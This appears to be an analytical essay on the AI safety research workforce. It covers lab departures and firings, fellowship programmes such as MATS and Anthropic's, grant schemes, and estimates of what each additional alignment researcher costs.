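Some researchers have left the labs because of the risks they see in AI. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Another Anthropic researcher resigned in the second week of September over the race to build a technology that people might not be able to control. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels was also leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research.

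People rarely announce that they are leaving for money, so public statements make departures on principle look more common than they are. But people who leave a lab for a non-profit usually give up future shares, which makes their stated reasons easier to believe. High pay at labs may also help some researchers become independent later, since someone who has already earned a few million dollars can afford to leave.

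Benton's move adds no one to alignment research, because Benton was already doing it. It may still be valuable, because an outside evaluator can publish findings that a company would prefer to keep private, and METR needs experienced staff more than Anthropic does.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

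Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but the case may affect recruitment either way, because researchers care whether they can disagree with an employer and keep their job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other researchers come to share that fear, labs will have to pay more to fill safety posts, and organisations such as METR will find it easier to compete with them.

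## Fellowships and grants for alignment research

Charities and governments that cannot match frontier-lab salaries can still pay for the months people spend learning alignment research and looking for a first job in it. The best-documented programme is MATS, the training organisation that interviewed employers and found a shortage of senior researchers. It has published enough about its applicants and alumni for a rough estimate of the cost of each additional researcher.

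### How MATS works

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher who supervises a project. For summer 2026, it offered a 12-week programme in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. The mentors came from frontier labs, AISI, METR and similar organisations. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a paid extension of 6 to 12 months.

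MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for that summer. A language model screened out about a tenth of them. MATS scored the rest on research, technical and personal skills and passed 804 to mentors, who ranked 189 as people they would take. MATS offered places to 126 and waitlisted the other 63.

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants for 63 places. Applications grew fivefold over the next two and a half years, but the stipend rose only from $4,800 to about $5,000 a month, so higher pay cannot explain the growth. Interest in AI also grew enormously, and applying became easier. In 2023–24 most mentors set their applicants demanding questions and tasks, whereas in 2026 everyone began with one general form. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 1,296 to 2,210 in the round that introduced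 central review.

Alumni of the early MATS programmes told MATS they would have accepted $2,160 a month on average, and 35% would have come for nothing. MATS cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30 and used the saving to admit about 18 more people. The survey could not reach people put off by the old stipend, and the alumni answered knowing how much the programme had helped them. One who would have come unpaid still valued the stipend as a sign that "this is a serious programme that expects to get serious people", whereas Ugandan villagers drew the opposite conclusion from higher pay for health work.

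MATS has raised its stipend for 2027 to $19,200, 28% more than in summer 2026. The increase costs about $500,000 for 120 fellows, which would have paid for 12 more fellows at the 2026 cost per fellow. With 17 applicants for every offer, MATS hardly needs the raise to fill its places. The raise makes more sense if it attracts experienced people, who give up more income to come, or if it keeps the best applicants from going to better-paid programmes.

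### Anthropic, Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project

Anthropic, a frontier lab, runs one of those better-paid programmes. It has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months of safety research supervised by Anthropic staff, with about $15,000 a month for computing. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS paid that summer. The stipend and computing budget together come to roughly $125,000 per fellow.

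Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. An earlier advertisement said that over 80% had produced papers. The newer publication figure may be lower because recent fellows have not had time to publish, or because the two figures count different things.

Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes grants to individuals who want to change career. Its *Career development and transition funding* covers degrees, unpaid internships and independent study, among other things. Its examples include a physics PhD spending six months learning machine learning and a professor taking a year's sabbatical to explore alignment. Few other funders pay for protected time like the sabbatical.

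Unlike most fellowships, the programme also looks for cases where its money "would make a difference", and Coefficient Giving may turn down good applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. This should reduce the number of recipients who would have entered the field anyway, though applicants know the funder wants to hear that they need the money. Whether someone can find other money is also not quite the same as whether they would change career without the grant. Alexandra Souly, whom Coefficient Giving presents as a success, used her grant to leave a software job at Microsoft for a master's degree and now tests AI models for signs of misalignment at AISI.

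The Alignment Project targets people who already do research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts its first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus access to computing and advice from AISI's researchers. The average grant was around £450,000. About one applicant in thirteen won, so even a £1 million grant was worth only about £75,000 in expected funds to an applicant. Myers estimated that a medical researcher needs about $4 million in expected funds to change direction by 30%. Mathematicians and computer scientists have less equipment to replace, but sums of this size probably attract mainly people whose work is already close to alignment or who already wanted to move there.

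The grants may also be hard to build a career on. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. AISI has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who took on doctoral students with first-round money cannot count on more. In biomedical research, newcomers fared badly when funding stopped growing after 2003.

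### What alumni do afterwards

MATS said in its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It now gives 75% for alumni who finished before 2026, out of 631 alumni in all. The newer figure is more useful because people who have just finished are often still on a paid extension, so their current work is weak evidence of whether they will stay in the field.

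Survey figures depend heavily on who replied. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, and 78% of them were doing alignment research. If none of the alumni who did not reply were doing so, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. The 78% includes 29% who were working independently. Some of them may have been living on short grants while looking for a post, as one respondent reported doing for years.

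A second survey, run by MATS in 2025, is even harder to interpret. It had 123 replies, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The summary puts the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at between 50% and over 80%, depending on the cohort, but the table gives 83% to 100%. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at frontier labs and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations. Even if some people counted a lab's safety team as both, these numbers support only the claim that most respondents were still in the field.

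Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examines the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS, rather than relying on replies. About 80% were working in AI safety, though Clay judged this by eye without a formal definition and calls the result directional. The sample includes only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it. More than a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can each count the same person as a success.

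None of these figures has a comparison group. An 80% rate would be remarkable if participants had planned to work in another field, but not if they had already decided on alignment research. As with the NSF fellowship, selectors chose people who looked likely to succeed, so the share who stay reflects both selection and the programme's effect.

### What an added researcher costs

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how they would most likely have spent that winter without it. About 24% said they would have done alignment research alone, 13% alignment research with a mentor, 21% other work at a technology company, and 13% classes. The rest had other plans.

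The cost per added researcher is then

cost per fellow ÷ (share who stay − share who would have come anyway)

MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 for its 2026 programmes, up from the $35,000 that Kidd, the head of MATS, gave for summer 2025. After the stipend and computing, $13,800 of the 2026 figure remains, which can hardly cover housing, staff and an extension. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six more months at the current extension stipend of $7,680 a month, the average cost rises to about $75,000, excluding computing during the extension.

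The table uses 75% as the share of fellows who stay in the field and varies the share who would have entered it anyway. The first row includes in that second share only the fellows who had a mentor lined up. The second row adds those who would have worked alone.

| Share who would have come anyway | Added researchers per 100 fellows | Cost per added researcher, 12 weeks only | Cost with a six-month extension |
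|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 62 | $66,000 | $122,000 |
| 37% | 38 | $107,000 | $198,000 |
| 60% | 15 | $272,000 | $502,000 |
| 70% | 5 | $816,000 | $1.5 million |
| 75% or more | None | | |

The survey answers describe a single winter, so they can't be used to tell which row is right. Some of the people with technology jobs would have applied again or found another way in within a year or two, which moves the answer down the table. Some who planned to work alone would have run out of money or confidence, which moves it up. Fellows may also have exaggerated how committed they already were, since they had just won places partly for their motivation. A figure between 37% and 70% seems plausible, but the cost varies eightfold across that range.

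Even if only one fellow in ten is an added researcher, MATS pays about $408,000 for each, compared with $1.6 million for the NSF fellowship on the same assumption. MATS is cheaper mainly because it lasts weeks instead of years and takes people after someone else has paid for their degrees.

Grants can also bring people into the field sooner, which a count of added researchers leaves out. Bryce Cai, another of Coefficient Giving's recipients, estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. If 70 of every 100 MATS fellows would have entered the field anyway, but a year later, the 12-week programme buys 70 extra years of work for $4.08 million, or about $58,000 a year, in addition to the five researchers it adds permanently. A funder who thinks the next few years matter most may care more about these earlier starts than about the number who stay.

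The true cost could be higher for two reasons. First, the $40,800 is the cost of one more fellow, but the 75% is an average over everyone MATS has admitted, and the last person admitted may be less likely to stay. Mentors' ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts (MATS, 2026), which suggests that quality has held up, although mentors may grade fellows against one another. Second, computing has become much more expensive. For winter 2027, MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing, which can be more than twice the stipend.

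### A test that would settle it

MATS already has most of what is needed for a good comparison. The 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list passed the same screening as the 126 who received offers, and each had at least one mentor willing to take them. Someone could look up both groups' public profiles three years later, as Clay did for 647 people, without relying on survey responses.

Mentors preferred the people who got offers, so those people would differ from the rejected applicants even without the programme, though the difference may be small. Information in the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they then did. If mentors cannot predict performance much better than this, their ranking of the last few applicants is largely luck.

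One cohort would give only a rough estimate. If 75% of those offered places and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in alignment three years later, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29. That interval would rule out the top of the table but not the bottom. MATS now runs three programmes a year, and pooling three cohorts of this size would narrow the interval to about 7 to 23. The estimate would also need adjusting for people who decline an offer or move up from the waiting list.

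Comparing applicants just above and below the earlier cut-off, where a score decides who reaches the mentors, would be closer to the Norwegian study of university applicants. But few people just above that cut-off get in. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* reports that 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of empirical applicants who reached mentors received offers. To estimate the effect of a place, we would divide the difference in later careers between the two groups by that 19%, which makes any random difference about five times as large. With 58 people in each group, the estimate would be uncertain by more than 90 percentage points either way. The offer rate also varies unevenly with score, and was under 2% in the fourth tenth.

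A lottery would give cleaner evidence than either. Mentors could name 60 applicants for the last 30 places in a cohort and fill those places at random, as Romer proposed for his fellowships. MATS says that the applicants it narrowly rejects are generally quite talented, so it would lose little. Some applicants who lost the draw would go to other fellowships, so the comparison would show what MATS adds beyond what the alternatives offer. A donor to MATS needs to know that, but a funder of all the programmes would also want to know what happened to people who got into none.

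### Whether the field can absorb more people

Fellows may take posts that other qualified people would have filled, because employers have too few senior staff to train many newcomers. In the late-2025 interviews, MATS found that employers therefore rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trust, than on job interviews or publications.

Fellowships suit this kind of hiring because a mentor watches the fellow work for three months and can vouch for the result. Some alumni surveyed in 2025 said MATS got them a mentor's reference, and more said it strengthened their CV. But a reference mainly helps one candidate over another. If an institute can supervise five new people a year, better references will help it choose the five but won't increase the number.

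Employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some would prefer four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people, though the research would suffer. A few larger organisations had the staff to supervise newcomers but could not get permission to create the posts, a problem that neither fellowships nor higher pay can solve.

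In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. If a mentor on $300,000 a year spends five hours a week with a fellow for 12 weeks, that time is worth about $9,000, which is small compared with a fellowship's other costs. This figure understates the loss if funders cannot buy more of the mentor's time at any price. Some mentors would have spent the winter supervising people in another programme, so a new fellowship may partly compete with existing ones for the same supervisors.

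Still, the number of mentors has grown faster than the shortage might suggest. MATS had 23 mentors for 63 fellows that winter and about 100 for some 120 fellows in summer 2026. Many senior people will evidently supervise one person for 12 weeks with a research manager's help, but far fewer can take on a permanent junior colleague. MATS has responded with a longer programme for experienced researchers. The programme, described in *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, offers up to 30 residents a year 6 to 24 months of support. If residents go on to lead teams, each could create several junior posts.

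Retention matters as much as recruitment. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise two juniors, who need four years to become supervisors themselves. If all the juniors stay, the field has 300 supervisors after four years and can train 600 people at a time. If half of them leave, it has 200 supervisors and can train 400. Paying experienced people enough to stay may therefore increase the number of newcomers more than paying the newcomers would.

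Money is unlikely to be the main limit soon. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team granted over $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that very few people can judge what to fund. The post advertises grantmaking jobs, so Coefficient Giving has reason to stress the shortage. But if even a tenth of that money reaches a field with a fixed number of supervisors, much of it will go to higher pay for existing researchers, as Goolsbee found with physicists in the 1980s.

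### AI tools and the demand for junior researchers

The interviews suggest that AI tools are raising the standard newcomers have to meet. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by a model, while junior ones often accept it and leave someone else to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and they expected what researchers call taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, to become more valuable.

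The employers may be wrong about taste, because models may also learn to choose experiments well. Models could take longer to learn which questions are worth asking, since alignment research includes questions where nobody agrees on what a good answer looks like. But a programme that selects and trains people to plan experiments may be preparing them for work that models will largely do by the time those people look for a permanent post.

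The opposite conclusion is also arguable. If one person with AI tools can run a research programme that used to need a team, an institute with few supervisors could get much more out of each one, and an independent fellow could make progress with less supervision. The fellow would need enough judgement to notice when the model was wrong, which is the ability employers found lacking in juniors. Alignment researchers have a further reason to keep that ability, because the model they rely on may be the one whose behaviour they are studying.

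Employers' forecasts have a poor record in other technical fields, and nobody has checked how accurate these are. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues carried out 31 similar interviews for MATS. When a reader asked how well that assessment had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked, but that its broad categories of researcher still seemed useful.

Short programmes have an advantage when demand is this hard to predict. A student who begins a six-year doctorate in 2027 has to guess what alignment teams will need in 2033. MATS can change its selection criteria and projects every few months, and it has started to shift the balance of its spending from people towards computing. Compared with summer 2026, its technical fellows in winter 2027 will have up to four times the computing budget and a 28% higher stipend.

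### Alumni who join frontier labs

Over a third of past fellows in Anthropic's programme joined the company, and many MATS alumni also work at labs. People who care about AI safety disagree about whether a charity should count this as a success.

People who favor fellows joining AI labs point out that some of the work can only be done there. The employers MATS interviewed distinguished research on new safety methods from building those methods into a product without making it worse at other things. Outsiders cannot properly study the second kind of work. Labs mostly fill those engineering posts from their own staff, so hiring fellows onto their research teams may be one of the few ways outside ideas reach the people who train models. Many MATS mentors work at labs, so an alumnus who goes to Anthropic or Google DeepMind may later supervise fellows.

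Critics answer that charities are paying for recruitment that rich companies could easily afford. Anthropic spends about $125,000 per fellow on stipends and computing in its own programme, and 35% of fellows join the company. It is therefore willing to spend roughly $360,000 per recruit, although it also gets the research. When a charity spends $40,800 training and screening a fellow who then joins a lab, it saves the lab a good part of that recruitment cost. The hire may also not increase the number of people working on alignment, if the lab had already decided how many safety staff to employ and would otherwise have hired someone as good.

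A more serious worry is that fellowships supply people who make models more capable. The number appears low in the available counts. In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of MATS respondents worked on AI capabilities, although people who had moved to such jobs may have been less likely to reply. In a comment on his review, Clay wrote that about 4.5% of the 647 alumni, or around 30 people, had jobs at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Since 80% work in AI safety, there are about 18 alumni in the field for each one in such a job. The losses would outweigh the gains only if the average person in those jobs did enough harm to outweigh the good done by about 18 safety researchers.

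That comparison is too simple. Some of the 30 would have joined a lab without a fellowship, and some of the 80% would have worked in safety anyway. A safety team's work can also make a product easier to sell, and a company can move the team's members to other projects. Counting job titles doesn't capture this and will become less informative as the programmes broaden. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for Anthropic's January 2027 fellowships in safety and security, but also in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, a training method central to recent gains in capability. A future statistic about fellows who joined the company may therefore include people who don't work on alignment.

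Labs also pay for some research by people they do not employ. OpenAI has put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also among its backers. A charity that objects to subsidising labs could ask them to contribute to the cost of fellowships whose graduates they hire. It could also copy California's scheme for teachers and make fellows repay part of the award if they take a job outside safety at a frontier lab. About one in twenty fellows seem to take such jobs, so the condition would recover little money. The funder would also have to decide which lab jobs count as safety, and the condition might put off applicants who want to keep their options open.
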